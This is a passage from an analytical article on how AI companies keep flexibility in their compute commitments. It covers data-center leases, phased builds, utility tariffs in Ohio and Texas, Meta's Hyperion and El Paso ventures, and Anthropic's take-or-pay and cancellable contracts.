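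The arrangement is called Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land and power, and they provide and manage the buildings (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic leases what it needs. The first such data center opened in 2026. Anthropic already runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it can choose among them late, as long as the building's power and cooling suit the chips it picks.

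However, Anthropic does not put off committing to chips for long, since it arranges computing capacity 12 to 18 months before needing it. Forlini reports that Anthropic's five-year leases under Anthropic Direct already total $125.2 billion in rent. Other companies carry much of the debt. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describes a financing company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The financing company owes about $35 billion, and the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that.

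The early part of a project is not always easy to drop either. Some of Anthropic's power and data-center arrangements last 20 years, require payments whether or not it uses the capacity, and pass on fuel costs without a cap. Global Data Center Hub interprets such terms as necessary for developers to finance the power. A company that secures power early to keep its options open may therefore have to keep paying for it even if it abandons the project.

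### Building in phases

A builder can also divide a site into phases and stop between them. Lightwave reports that four or five years ago, the last phase of a typical five-phase project was a copy of the first, but successful operators now fix the design of only the first two phases and leave the other three open. For a one-gigawatt site with five equal phases, that would commit about $6 billion of the $15 billion for buildings.

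The main reason is that a data center takes 18 to 36 months to complete, while new generations of AI chips arrive every one to two years. A builder can't order transformers and switchgear until it has settled the design, and if it settles too early, the building may not suit the chips. Lightwave expects the next change to be a move to 800-volt direct current, which would require different power equipment throughout the building.

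Some operators pay for flexibility inside the phases they have fixed by installing more power capacity than they plan to use, or by leaving room for a cooling system they may never need. The extra cost is an option premium. The article's author works for Starline, which sells data-center power equipment, and so has an interest in recommending this. The lead times are still a good reason to keep later phases open.

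A company can build a data center in phases and still be committed to a grid contract for the whole site. AEP Ohio lets a customer raise its contracted capacity to the full amount over no more than four years, starting from at least half. A company that contracted for a gigawatt and then stopped after two of five equal phases would use at most 400 megawatts but pay for 850.

### What chips and buildings are worth to others

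Data-center buildings last for decades. Cleary Gottlieb puts the average life of an AI chip at around seven years, but notes some people believe it could be as short as three. Spread over 20 years, the $15 billion building in the example costs $0.75 billion a year. The $29 billion of chips costs $4.1 billion a year over seven years, or $9.7 billion a year over three.

Chips are a poor asset to own in a slump because their short life means they lose value while the owner waits for demand to recover. That short life also limits how long a bad purchase matters, since after about five years the owner has to decide whether to buy new chips and can use what it has learned. A bad decision to build lasts longer, but the building can house several generations of chips and several tenants if the owner pays to update its power and cooling.

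Older chips are renting well, which supports the longer estimates of chip life. CoreWeave told investors in September 2026 that a customer had renewed its rental of some A100 chips for three years at prices in line with typical one-year contracts, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020, so some of these chips could still be rented out nine years later. CoreWeave also reported that prices rose about 25 percent across its chip types in July.

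But these are rents during a shortage, so they don't show what an owner would get by selling thousands of chips after demand had fallen, when other owners would be selling too.

Buildings carry a similar risk. Cleary Gottlieb warns that tenants may move to newer, cheaper sites instead of renewing their leases. The data centers that Macquarie and GIC are developing for Anthropic will be "purpose-built" for its needs, which could make them less useful to anyone else.

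### When Ohio put a price on waiting in line

Ohio provides some evidence of how developers behave when a place in the grid queue becomes expensive. In the summer of 2025 AEP Ohio was not accepting new data centers, because 50 customers had asked for 30 gigawatts, roughly three times New York City's peak demand, as Tomich (2026), in *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*, reported. On July 9 the state's utility regulator, PUCO (2025), ordered the company to introduce special terms for data centers. They took effect two weeks later and apply to new sites of 25 megawatts or more:

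- The contract lasts for a build-up period of up to four years, plus eight more.
- A large customer pays for at least 85 percent of its contracted capacity, whether it uses the power or not.
- Unless it has a strong credit rating and plenty of cash, it must provide a guarantee or collateral for half of all its minimum charges when it signs.
- It can leave after the fifth year that follows the build-up period, for a fee equal to three years of minimum charges. Only three years of the contract remain by then, so leaving early saves almost nothing.

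The requests shrank in two steps.

| Stage | Data-center load |
|---|---|
| Interest before the new terms | About 30 gigawatts |
| Formal requests for a grid study | 13.0 gigawatts at 36 sites |
| Contracts signed by February 2026 | 5.6 gigawatts |

New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks* gives the last two figures. The first figure is less certain because AEP (2025) showed PJM a total Ohio queue of 38 gigawatts. All three figures exclude the 12.2 gigawatts that data centers had contracted for before the new terms, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026).

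AEP Ohio says speculative projects dropped out once they had to make financial commitments. The same thing happens in the staged example if a company that stops before construction owes $3 billion in grid charges. The company that thinks good and bad news are equally likely still values the site at $4 billion and buys it for $1 billion. The pessimist, who gives good news a one-in-ten chance, now expects to lose money and does not buy.

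The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which is challenging the terms in the state's Supreme Court, calls the 30 gigawatts a speculative claim that AEP made to the media and never used as a planning forecast. It also denies that AEP has reduced its actual forecast. Both sides therefore accept that much of the 30 gigawatts was never firm, but they disagree about whether the new terms changed anything beyond the size of the list.

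The two steps each removed about 57 percent of the remaining load, but may have done so for different reasons. At the first step, developers had to show control of a site and pay a study fee of at most $100,000. That fee is too small to stop a serious multibillion-dollar project, so the developers who left probably had no site, had no customer or already knew they would not accept the later terms. At the second step, developers saw the bill and the expected connection date, and some may have left because of the date.

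Other developers may have taken their projects elsewhere. Between late October 2025 and February 2026, AEP's contracted load across all its states doubled to 56 gigawatts. Most of the growth was in Texas, where contracted load rose from 13 to about 36 gigawatts, according to T&D World's *AEP Adds 28 GW in Four Months to Load Additions Forecast* (2026). The 12.2 gigawatts of earlier contracts may also have included many of the most advanced projects, leaving weaker ones in the queue.

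Large companies with good credit, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, also opposed the settlement, according to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026). These four proposed an alternative that the agency believes would have shifted costs to households. The long commitment evidently mattered even to companies that could easily afford the deposit.

Demand in Ohio has since risen again, mostly because of SB Energy's 10.4-gigawatt data center. The project also accounts for most of a 22 percent increase in AEP's contracted load, which reached 84 gigawatts in October 2026, according to Howland (2026), in *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*. The data center is nearly twice as large as the total capacity developers had signed for under the new terms by February. The plans include about 10.2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation, and PJM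 had not yet studied the project in mid-October, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM plans to study SoftBank’s Ohio AI project under state agreement approach*.

### The queue in Texas

Texas has a much longer queue. In June 2026, requests totaled 438 gigawatts, almost 90 percent of them for data centers. That month the state approved a process for reviewing a first group of projects called "Batch Zero" (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). By August the estimate was 474 gigawatts, more than five times the Texas grid's record demand. Governor Greg Abbott then ordered an audit of every data center in the queue, and the grid operator delayed Batch Zero (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*).

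The research firm BNEF estimated that the Texas audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data-center load and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). The delayed load is about a tenth of the queue. The added cost is at most $0.3 billion a gigawatt, which is around 1 percent of the price of a finished site with its chips, even at the lower costs per gross megawatt.

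## What flexibility does leasing a data center buy?

A company that leases a data center leaves the land, the grid contract and usually the construction to someone else, and pays rent once the building is ready. It normally still buys its own chips. Whether leasing is more flexible than owning depends on the terms. Meta has signed some leases that it can leave after four years and others that last for 18 to 20 years. In the shorter leases, it has also promised to cover much of the loss if it leaves and the building has fallen in value.

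### The rights in a lease

Many data-center leases give the tenant rights to renew, take neighboring space, sublet or leave early. A right to renew is worth most if the lease sets the renewal rent in advance. S&P Global, which rates data-center debt, notes that renewal clauses protect tenants against large rent increases. If the tenant must renew at the market rent, the right guarantees the space but doesn't protect against a higher rent.

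Grenadier (1995), in *Valuing Lease Contracts*, used real options to price leases of almost any kind, including those with rights to renew or cancel. The starting point is that leasing a building for ten years gives the same benefit as buying it and promising to give it away after ten years. Grenadier (2003), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Real Estate Leases*, applies this to buildings and adds the value of any extra right the landlord grants. In simplified form, the result is

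yearly rent = (H − C + O) × r/(1 − e^(−rT)).

- H is the value of the building today.
- C is today's value of owning the building from the end of the lease onward.
- O is the value of the extra right, such as an option to buy the building.
- r is the interest rate and T is the length of the lease in years. The last part of the formula spreads the total over the term.

The landlord must receive O in some form, or it would do better to lease the same building without the extra right. At 8 percent interest, a right worth $100 million adds about $29 million a year to the rent on a four-year lease and about $11 million on a 16-year lease.

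Grenadier also points out that a long lease with a right to cancel is economically the same as a short lease with a right to renew. The stated length of a lease is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what happens at the end of each term. In Grenadier's example, a tenant signs a ten-year lease at $20 per square foot. If rents have fallen well below $20 after three years, the tenant can pay a cancellation fee and sign a cheaper lease. The right to cancel insures the tenant against falling rents, and its price depends on how much rents move. For a lease with no end date, Grenadier calculates that the right adds 0.5 percent to the rent when demand volatility is 5 percent, and 131 percent when it is 40 percent.

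### Four years or sixteen

Suppose the market rent for a data center is $100 million a year. In four years it will move to $150 million or $50 million, with equal probability, and stay there for the next twelve. If we ignore interest, a landlord who always charged the market rent would expect to collect $1.6 billion over the 16 years. A 16-year lease at $100 million a year would bring in the same amount.

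Now suppose the tenant signs for four years, with a right to renew for twelve more at the same rent. It will renew if market rents rise and leave if they fall, so the landlord keeps the building only when it is worth less. To collect $1.6 billion on average, the landlord has to charge $130 million a year:

4 × 130 + ½ × (12 × 130) + ½ × (12 × 50) = 1,600.

The extra $30 million a year is the option premium. If the market rent could move only to $110 million or $90 million, the premium would be $6 million.

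The tenant can also pay for the right to leave by giving the landlord a residual value guarantee, a promise to cover part of the landlord's loss if the building is worth less than an agreed sum when the tenant leaves. In this example, the landlord loses $600 million in rent over twelve years if the market falls and the tenant leaves. The table shows how the rent changes with the share of that loss the tenant covers. The last column assumes the tenant no longer needs the building.

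| Lease | Yearly rent | Total cost if rents rise and the tenant stays | Total cost if rents fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years, renewable, no guarantee | $130 million | $2,080 million | $520 million |
| 4 years, renewable, half the loss guaranteed | $115 million | $1,840 million | $760 million |
| 4 years, renewable, all of the loss guaranteed | $100 million | $1,600 million | $1,000 million |
| 16 years, with a right to sublet | $100 million | $1,600 million | $1,000 million |
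| 16 years, with no right to sublet | $100 million | $1,600 million | $1,600 million |

A four-year lease with a full guarantee costs the tenant exactly as much as a 16-year lease that it can sublet. With the guarantee, the tenant doesn't pay a premium for the option to leave after four years, but it also loses the protection that the premium would have bought.

### Meta's lease at Hyperion

The Hyperion campus in Louisiana has a lease of this kind. In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. The funds own 80 percent of the venture, and Meta owns the rest and manages the construction. The venture expects to spend about $27 billion on buildings, power, cooling and network connections.

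Meta can leave at the end of any four-year term over the 20 years, while Bisnow reports that leases this size typically run at least ten years. In its first-quarter 2026 report, Meta puts the rent for the first term at $12.31 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year.

Four years of rent would not repay the $27.3 billion the venture borrowed. Meta therefore gave a residual value guarantee, which it said was "to balance this optionality in a cost-efficient manner". The guaranteed value starts at about $28 billion and falls over time, and Meta would owe any shortfall if certain other conditions are met. The guarantee lasts for the first 16 years of operation, so it covers the breaks in 2033, 2037 and 2041. According to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025), the guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders.

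Meta has little freedom before 2033. According to the finance blogger highyieldharry, in *Credit's role in the AI Buildout*, Meta cannot end the lease during construction and owes full rent from June 1, 2029, even if the buildings are late. Meta also pays any construction costs above 105 percent of the budget.

### What leaving in 2033 would cost

Meta's filing does not give the guaranteed value for 2033, but highyieldharry reports that the guarantee should stay above what the venture still owes. The bonds pay 6.58 percent interest, so if the venture repays them in equal yearly installments between 2029 and 2049, it will still owe about $24 billion in 2033.

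The table compares Meta's position with that of a company that built the same campus with its own borrowing and sold it in 2033. It uses $24 billion as the guaranteed value. The owner pays 5.44 percent interest, the rate on Meta's own long-term bonds according to the investment blogger findvalue23 in *Study*.

| Value of the campus in 2033 | Guarantee payment | Tenant's total, with four years' rent | Owner's loss, with four years' interest |
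|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $0 | $12.3 billion | $2.9 billion |
| $24 billion | $0 | $12.3 billion | $8.9 billion |
| $12 billion | $12 billion | $24.3 billion | $20.9 billion |
| $6 billion | $18 billion | $30.3 billion | $26.9 billion |

These figures are rough. Interest during construction would add two or three billion dollars to the owner's loss, and Meta would get some of its rent back through its 20 percent stake. Even so, Meta would lose about as much by leaving in a slump as it would by owning the campus and selling it.

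The exit is valuable if Meta no longer needs the campus but other companies do. Meta can then avoid 16 years of further rent, about $49 billion at the initial rate, and owe little or nothing under the guarantee. The lease therefore protects Meta if its own plans change, but much less if demand for AI computing collapses, because other companies would not want the campus either.

Two credit-rating agencies disagree about how much weight to give the guarantee. S&P gives it no value, IFR reports, because it expects the campus to be worth enough that Meta would owe nothing even if it left. The venture's financing company hired S&P to analyze the deal. Moody's (2026), in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk*, considers it plausible that Meta will either renew or leave and make a large payment, so it may raise its estimate of Meta's debt. S&P's view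 fits today's market, where vacancy is about 1 percent and tenants have quickly taken space that others gave up, according to the newsletter datacenterrichness. But if the market is still that tight in 2033, Meta will probably want to keep the campus.

Moody's also notes that the decision to renew will depend on more than rent. Each break comes at about the time Meta would have to replace its chips. At IREN's prices, new chips and servers for Hyperion's first 2 gigawatts would cost about $58 billion, nearly five times the rent for the next four years. Meta can skip that purchase whether it rents or owns the building.

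### The same terms in El Paso

In July 2026, Meta used almost the same structure for a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas. Funds managed by BlackRock own 80 percent of the venture, according to Meta (2026). The first term is again four years, with four options to extend.

| | Hyperion | El Paso |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | About $27 billion | About $14 billion |
| Debt | $27.3 billion | $12.5 billion |
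| Guaranteed value at the start | About $28 billion | About $13 billion |

In both cases the guaranteed value is 3 to 4 percent above the debt, which suggests that the parties set it mainly to protect the lenders. By September 30, 2026, Meta's guarantees on the two campuses came to as much as $41.5 billion, and its maximum exposure to the ventures was $68.4 billion (Sean, 2026, *Sale-Leaseback, Explained*). The exposure figure includes rent that Meta will owe even if it leaves at the first opportunity.

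Meta also pays for the arrangement through higher interest, since the rent has to cover the venture's debt. The interest rate on the Hyperion bonds is 1.14 percentage points higher than on Meta's own. findvalue23 estimates the extra cost at about $6.5 billion over 24 years, assuming none of the debt is repaid during that time, but it would be closer to $5 billion with the repayment schedule used above. Only part of this extra cost is an option premium, because Meta is also paying to keep the debt off its balance sheet.

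### Long leases with few exits

Most landlords cannot offer a four-year lease, because their lenders would not accept it. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) explains that rating agencies give little or no credit for renewals the tenant is free to refuse, so a landlord can borrow only against rent from the first term. The law firm worked on the financing of Hyperion and of an Oracle-backed campus in Michigan. Leases commonly run 15 years, with options to extend. If lenders counted only first-term rent, they would count less than half of the $16 billion headline figure for Fluidstack's leases with TeraWulf.

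Clifford Chance calls a tenant's right to end the lease for any reason a "non-starter" for a highly rated bond. It advises landlords to allow termination only for serious problems, such as the landlord's repeated failure to meet its obligations, and to charge a fee based on the remaining debt. Hyperion's lease could be short because Meta's guarantee protects the lenders when the rent stops.

The Michigan campus has the more usual lease terms. The rating agency KBRA rated its $14 billion of notes BBB, citing limited rights to terminate, a fixed date for rent to begin and few ways for the tenant to reduce its payments. Lenders can get their money back even if the tenant does not renew.

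A lease like this can restrict a company more than owning the building would. An owner whose plans change can sell the building, borrow against it or convert it to another use. A tenant can do none of these without the landlord's agreement, and Moody's warns that large lease commitments reduce hyperscalers' flexibility for this reason. The right to sublet matters most, and in the earlier example it reduced the cost of an unwanted building from $1.6 billion to $1 billion. The Michigan lease allows subletting, but a subtenant in a weak market would pay less than the original rent. Transferring the whole lease can be harder still, because Clifford Chance advises landlords to keep the original guarantor responsible unless the new tenant meets an agreed standard.

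### Bargaining when capacity is scarce

Tenants now demand penalties of more than $5 million a day if a data center is late, up from about $1 million earlier in 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI Data Center Penalty Clauses Surged to $5M a Day* (2026) attributes these figures to the technology publication The Information and concludes that tenants can dictate terms. At that rate, a seven-month delay would cost the developer more than $1 billion.

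Cleary Gottlieb, by contrast, reports that some people in the industry think developers with available electricity now have more leverage than hyperscalers. It also reports that tenants have had to accept weaker termination rights because lenders insist on reliable rent.

Both accounts can be right if tenants care more about getting capacity soon than about being able to leave. In the staged example, a gigawatt of chips waiting for power costs about $24 million a day in interest and lost value. A $5 million penalty would cover only about a fifth of that, so a tenant has good reason to ask for the penalty and may accept a longer commitment or higher rent in exchange. Agreeing carries little risk for a developer that already has its power connection, but a large one for a developer still waiting for the utility.

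Cleary Gottlieb warns that late delivery may also let the tenant terminate the lease. A tenant that still wants the building will probably collect the penalty for late delivery and wait, but one that has changed its mind may welcome the chance to leave. The right to terminate is worth most to the tenant when demand has fallen, which is also when the developer would struggle to find a replacement.

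Scarcity affects the price of long leases too. In Grenadier's model, competition among many developers prevents sustained rent increases, so long leases tend to cost less per year than short ones. With only a few developers, supply responds less to rising rents, and long leases tend to cost more per year. If access to power limits how many developers can build, a tenant should expect to pay more for a right to renew at today's rent.

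### Does leasing show doubt about demand?

A four-year lease could mean that Meta doubts it will need the building for long. This reading has some support. Meta wrote in its filing that the Hyperion venture provides "strategic optionality and flexibility" as AI markets and technologies develop, and it accepted a higher interest rate to get the deal. Van Nieuwerburgh also lists uncertainty about future computing needs among the reasons hyperscalers lease.

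But a company that feared a general fall in demand would want someone else to bear the loss if the campus lost its value. Meta kept most of that risk by guaranteeing the campus's value. It also kept investing, and the cost of Hyperion grew from $10 billion to more than $50 billion in under two years (Stan, 2026, *Meta’s Hyperion data centre hits $50bn and splits a town*). In July 2026, the month of the El Paso deal, Meta signed about $68 billion of other data-center leases with terms of 18 to 20 years, BTW Media reports. Those long leases are hard to explain if Meta expects to need the space for only a few years.

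Borrowing limits explain the structure better. Meta earned $26.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so it could itself have borrowed the money for Hyperion, but that would have added to its reported debt. The Information describes the project as a model for cash-rich technology companies that want to spend heavily on AI without hurting their credit ratings. Capacity contrasts Meta's approach with that of Oracle, which has kept more of its debt on its books and faced criticism from rating agencies.

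Under US accounting rules, shorter lease terms let companies report smaller liabilities. A company must count the rent for a renewal period as a liability only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a likelihood above 70 percent. It records a payment under a residual value guarantee only if that payment is probable. Suppose Meta thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it will renew. It then records neither the later rent nor a guarantee payment, although it will owe the rent if it stays and may owe the guarantee payment if it leaves. If it renewed every time at the initial rate, it would pay about $62 billion over 20 years, five times the $12.31 billion it now reports. A short term in a filing may therefore reflect the accounting benefit more than a forecast of demand.

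According to IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), Meta's auditor, EY, accepted Meta's decision to leave the venture's debt off its balance sheet but flagged the decision as a critical audit matter, a label auditors use for especially difficult judgments.

Speed is a weaker explanation for these two campuses. Meta says its partnerships let it build faster, but construction had begun at both sites before it announced the ventures. Meta still manages the work, and the partners mainly supplied money. Speed is a better reason to lease when the developer already has a power connection.

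## Which computing contracts can be cancelled, reduced or expanded?

A company that rents computing may have to keep paying for ten years, even though it doesn't have to own the building or the chips. Anthropic must pay Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, however little computing it uses. From early 2027, Anthropic can end its contracts with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, and so can SpaceX. The table lists contracts roughly from the firmest terms to the loosest.

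| Term | Example | Who holds the right |
|---|---|---|
| Firm minimum | Anthropic with Google, Amazon and Microsoft | Anthropic can leave only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |
| Mutual exit right | Anthropic with SpaceX | Either company, on 90 days' notice after an initial period |
| Conditional commitment | Anthropic with Nscale | Anthropic, but only if Nscale misses a deadline or an agreed standard |
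| Growth in steps | OpenAI with AMD | OpenAI earns rights to AMD shares as it buys more chips |
| Letter of intent | Microsoft with Nscale | Usually either company, at any time |

A letter of intent records a plan but normally does not oblige either side to carry it out. Microsoft signed one for the West Virginia site that Anthropic now plans to use, then withdrew, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (2026).

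### Minimum payments

A firm commitment, also called take-or-pay, is a sum the buyer owes whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic disclosed three in the version of its IPO prospectus filed on November 2, 2026. The amounts, dates and yearly averages come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
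| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

A week earlier, Anthropic had given a figure of about $114.5 billion for Google (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The two companies kept amending their agreement through October, which may explain the increase.

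*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that if Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, with some adjustments and exceptions. For example, if it had bought only $100 billion of computing from Google by July 2033, it would owe roughly another $21 billion.

Anthropic cannot cancel any of the three contracts just because it needs less computing. The Microsoft contract is slightly looser, since Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver on time. This right could matter, because Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was running late.

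Anthropic's customers have much more freedom than it does. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, compared with the $276.2 billion it now owes the three cloud companies. If demand for its models fell, its revenue could drop within months while its minimum payments to the cloud companies stayed the same.

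Committing to such minimums is therefore stronger evidence of confidence than signing contracts of the same size that are easy to exit. But that confidence may only be about demand for AI over the next seven to ten years, which could be strong without AGI. Together, the minimums average about $34 billion a year, or half of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

### When either side can leave

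Between May and October 2026, Anthropic signed and amended several agreements to rent Nvidia chips from SpaceX. They run into 2029 and could cost up to $120.5 billion. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares how the two companies describe the agreements in their filings. Anthropic expects SpaceX to deliver the last of the capacity in December 2026, and will then pay about $3.1 billion a month.

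Neither Anthropic nor SpaceX can give notice during an initial period, which ends in January 2027 under one agreement and in March under the other. After that, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice, so the first agreement could end as early as the beginning of April and the second as early as the end of May. If either company gave notice as soon as it could, Anthropic would pay SpaceX roughly $12 to $19 billion from December onward, or 10 to 15 percent of the $120.5 billion. The exact amount depends on how the monthly fee is divided between the two agreements.

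If Anthropic needed less computing, it would probably cut its SpaceX contract first. Once its spending with Google is down to the contract minimum, using less would save nothing, because Anthropic has to pay the difference. The right to leave SpaceX is valuable because leaving would save about $37 billion a year at the full rate, more than the average yearly minimums of the three cloud companies combined.

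SpaceX's right to leave takes away much of the contract's other benefit, a secure supply at a known price. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $100 a month for computing, and a year later the market price is equally likely to be $150 or $50. The buyer still needs the computing, and anyone with a right to leave can do so at no cost.

| Who can leave | Buyer pays if the market price rises | Buyer pays if the market price falls | Average |
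|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Buyer only | $100 | $50 | $75 |
| Seller only | $150 | $100 | $125 |
| Either | $150 | $50 | $100 |

If only the buyer can leave a contract, it should expect to pay a premium for that option, like the tenant with a renewable four-year lease. If either side can leave, the buyer ends up paying the market price whether prices rise or fall. It can leave a contract that has become too expensive, but it has no protection against a shortage because the supplier can leave too.

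In a real shortage, the buyer might not find a replacement at any price. Anthropic arranges computing 12 to 18 months before it needs it, so a 90-day notice from SpaceX could leave a gap of nine to fifteen months. The gap would be large. Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or $3.3 billion a month, which is only slightly more than it will soon pay SpaceX alone. (Short-term computing also costs more, so SpaceX's share of the capacity is smaller than its share of the spending.)

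Anthropic says it will replace short-term computing with long-term capacity as that becomes available. But Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out in *Anthropic, Amended* that SpaceX could give notice before then. The earliest notice could come in January 2027, while Nscale's West Virginia campus, for example, is not due to start operating until 2028.

### Musk's 180-day lease

SpaceX first disclosed the terms of its computing deal with Anthropic on May 20, 2026, in its IPO filing. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice, according to the passage Willison (2026) quotes. The headline figure in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) is the total for the full three years, although the article also mentions the right to end the deal early.

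About a week later Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, described the deal as a 180-day lease with a 90-day notice period for both sides. He wrote, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's," in a post quoted in The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. He promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp" but added that SpaceX might need the computing back if supply became very tight.

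Musk's description fits SpaceX's final prospectus, issued in June, which added that the right to give notice began only after the first three months. With 90 days' notice, the deal would last at least about 180 days. At $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic had firmly committed to at most $7.5 billion, a sixth of the headline figure. The deal would run to May 2029 only if neither company ended it early.

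SpaceX also had a legal reason to emphasize that the Anthropic agreements could be ended, because US rules require a company to publish any contract on which its business substantially depends. When Securities and Exchange Commission staff asked about the agreements, SpaceX replied that either party could leave "without adverse contractual consequences". It added that it could easily find other customers for the capacity or use it for its own models. If so, leaving would cost SpaceX little, and Anthropic cannot rely on the threat of lost rent to keep SpaceX in the deal.

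The October terms commit the companies for somewhat longer than the June terms did, moving the earliest date either can give notice from about August 2026 to January 2027. The monthly payment has also grown about two and a half times.

### When the contract depends on the supplier

Buyers often sign for computing in a data center that does not exist yet. *Data Center Outsourcing* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, explains that these buyers are purchasing a future service that depends on power, permits, construction and equipment. It advises both sides to state in the contract who bears each risk. One way to do this is a conditional commitment, which takes effect only if something else happens, such as the supplier obtaining financing.

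Anthropic can end its six-year contract with Nscale if the financing is not in place by a set deadline, according to Dina (2026), in *Huang told Nscale to ‘try less sleep’*. Nscale disclosed in its IPO filings that it had not yet secured the money to build or equip the first building in West Virginia. It has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain the money.

Even if Nscale raises the money, it must also meet construction milestones and strict standards for continuous supply, and Anthropic may be able to end the contract if it does not, 李 reports in *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO*. Anthropic's payments also depend on what Nscale delivers. They could reach about $44.6 billion under four separate contracts, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Anthropic, Nscale Talks on Second Computing Deal* (2026).

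These conditions give Anthropic a way out, but it cannot choose when to use it.

| | Nscale gets the financing in time | Nscale misses the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic still wants the computing | It gets the computing on the agreed terms | It has to wait, renegotiate or look elsewhere |
| Anthropic no longer wants the computing | It has to pay for what Nscale delivers | It can leave |

The financing condition releases Anthropic only if Nscale fails to raise the money, and Anthropic can then lose computing it still wants. A real option to cancel would release Anthropic whenever it no longer wanted the computing.

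Nscale would probably have more trouble raising the money if Anthropic no longer wanted the computing, because lenders are also likely to hold back when demand for computing is weak. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that Anthropic will no longer want the computing, and that Nscale would fail to raise the money 30 percent of the time in that case and 10 percent of the time otherwise. The financing condition would free Anthropic from an unwanted contract in 15 percent of cases and put computing it wanted at risk in 5 percent. An option to cancel would free it in 50 percent of cases without putting any computing it wanted at risk.

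Other companies can also affect Anthropic's chance of getting out of its contract. In late October, Nvidia was in talks to guarantee the value of Nscale's building. If Nscale missed construction payments, Nvidia would temporarily take charge of the site and help look for another owner and tenant, according to Dina. The guarantee would make lenders more willing to lend, so Anthropic could be more confident of getting its computing but would be less likely to have a chance to leave.

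A conditional contract can become harder to leave than one that either party can end. Once Nscale has its financing and delivers on time, Anthropic may owe it payments for six years, whereas Anthropic can end its SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice.

Other Anthropic contracts are also conditional. Its commitment to AMD depends on agreement on certain pricing, financing and capacity terms, and most of its contract with the neocloud Lambda ends if Lambda cannot secure a lease on its building. Cape Fear Advisors notes that Anthropic's prospectus combines such contracts with those Anthropic can terminate, for a total of about $213.8 billion. The total therefore does not show how much spending Anthropic could cancel by choice.

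### Deals that grow in steps

A supplier can also reward a customer for buying more. In October 2025, AMD announced that OpenAI would deploy six gigawatts of its AI chips over several years, starting with one gigawatt. AMD gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares directly from AMD, for up to 160 million shares at one cent each.

OpenAI can use the first batch of warrants only once the first gigawatt is in place, and further batches as its purchases grow toward six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach set targets, which rise to $600 for the last batch.

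The warrants are options on AMD's shares and do not by themselves oblige OpenAI to buy any chips. They work like a volume discount. If the shares were divided equally among the gigawatts, OpenAI would get about 27 million per gigawatt. At $200 a share, these would be worth $5.3 billion, or about a tenth of the $50 billion that Nvidia's Jensen Huang estimated a gigawatt of data center would cost. OpenAI might therefore buy a gigawatt that it would otherwise turn down, and an outsider who ignored the shares would overestimate OpenAI's confidence in demand. The incentive would weaken in a slump, because AMD's share price would probably miss its targets.

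According to Zinner, Amazon has also agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion of further financing, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. If Anthropic stopped growing before the next milestone, it would give up the next $5 billion, so stopping would be costly even if no contract imposes a cancellation fee.

A large future purchase can be a commitment, rather than an option to expand, even when its price is uncertain. Anthropic has committed to buy more capacity that uses TPUs, Google's own AI chips, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It expects to pay $125 to $150 billion, on top of the $121.3 billion minimum for Google's cloud. The amount depends on prices, how much capacity the suppliers deliver, how it is deployed, and whether certain deployment conditions are met. The $25 billion range reflects this uncertainty and does not mean that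 Anthropic may choose the lower figure. Anthropic leaves the estimate out of its table of contractual commitments.

Buyers can also expand without an option, by negotiating a new agreement. Anthropic more than doubled its monthly commitment to SpaceX between June and October, and in October it was discussing a second $45 billion contract with Nscale. In a negotiation, the supplier can refuse or ask for a higher price, so a buyer has an option to expand only if the supplier has already promised the extra capacity on agreed terms.

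### Is the total a ceiling, a floor or an estimate?

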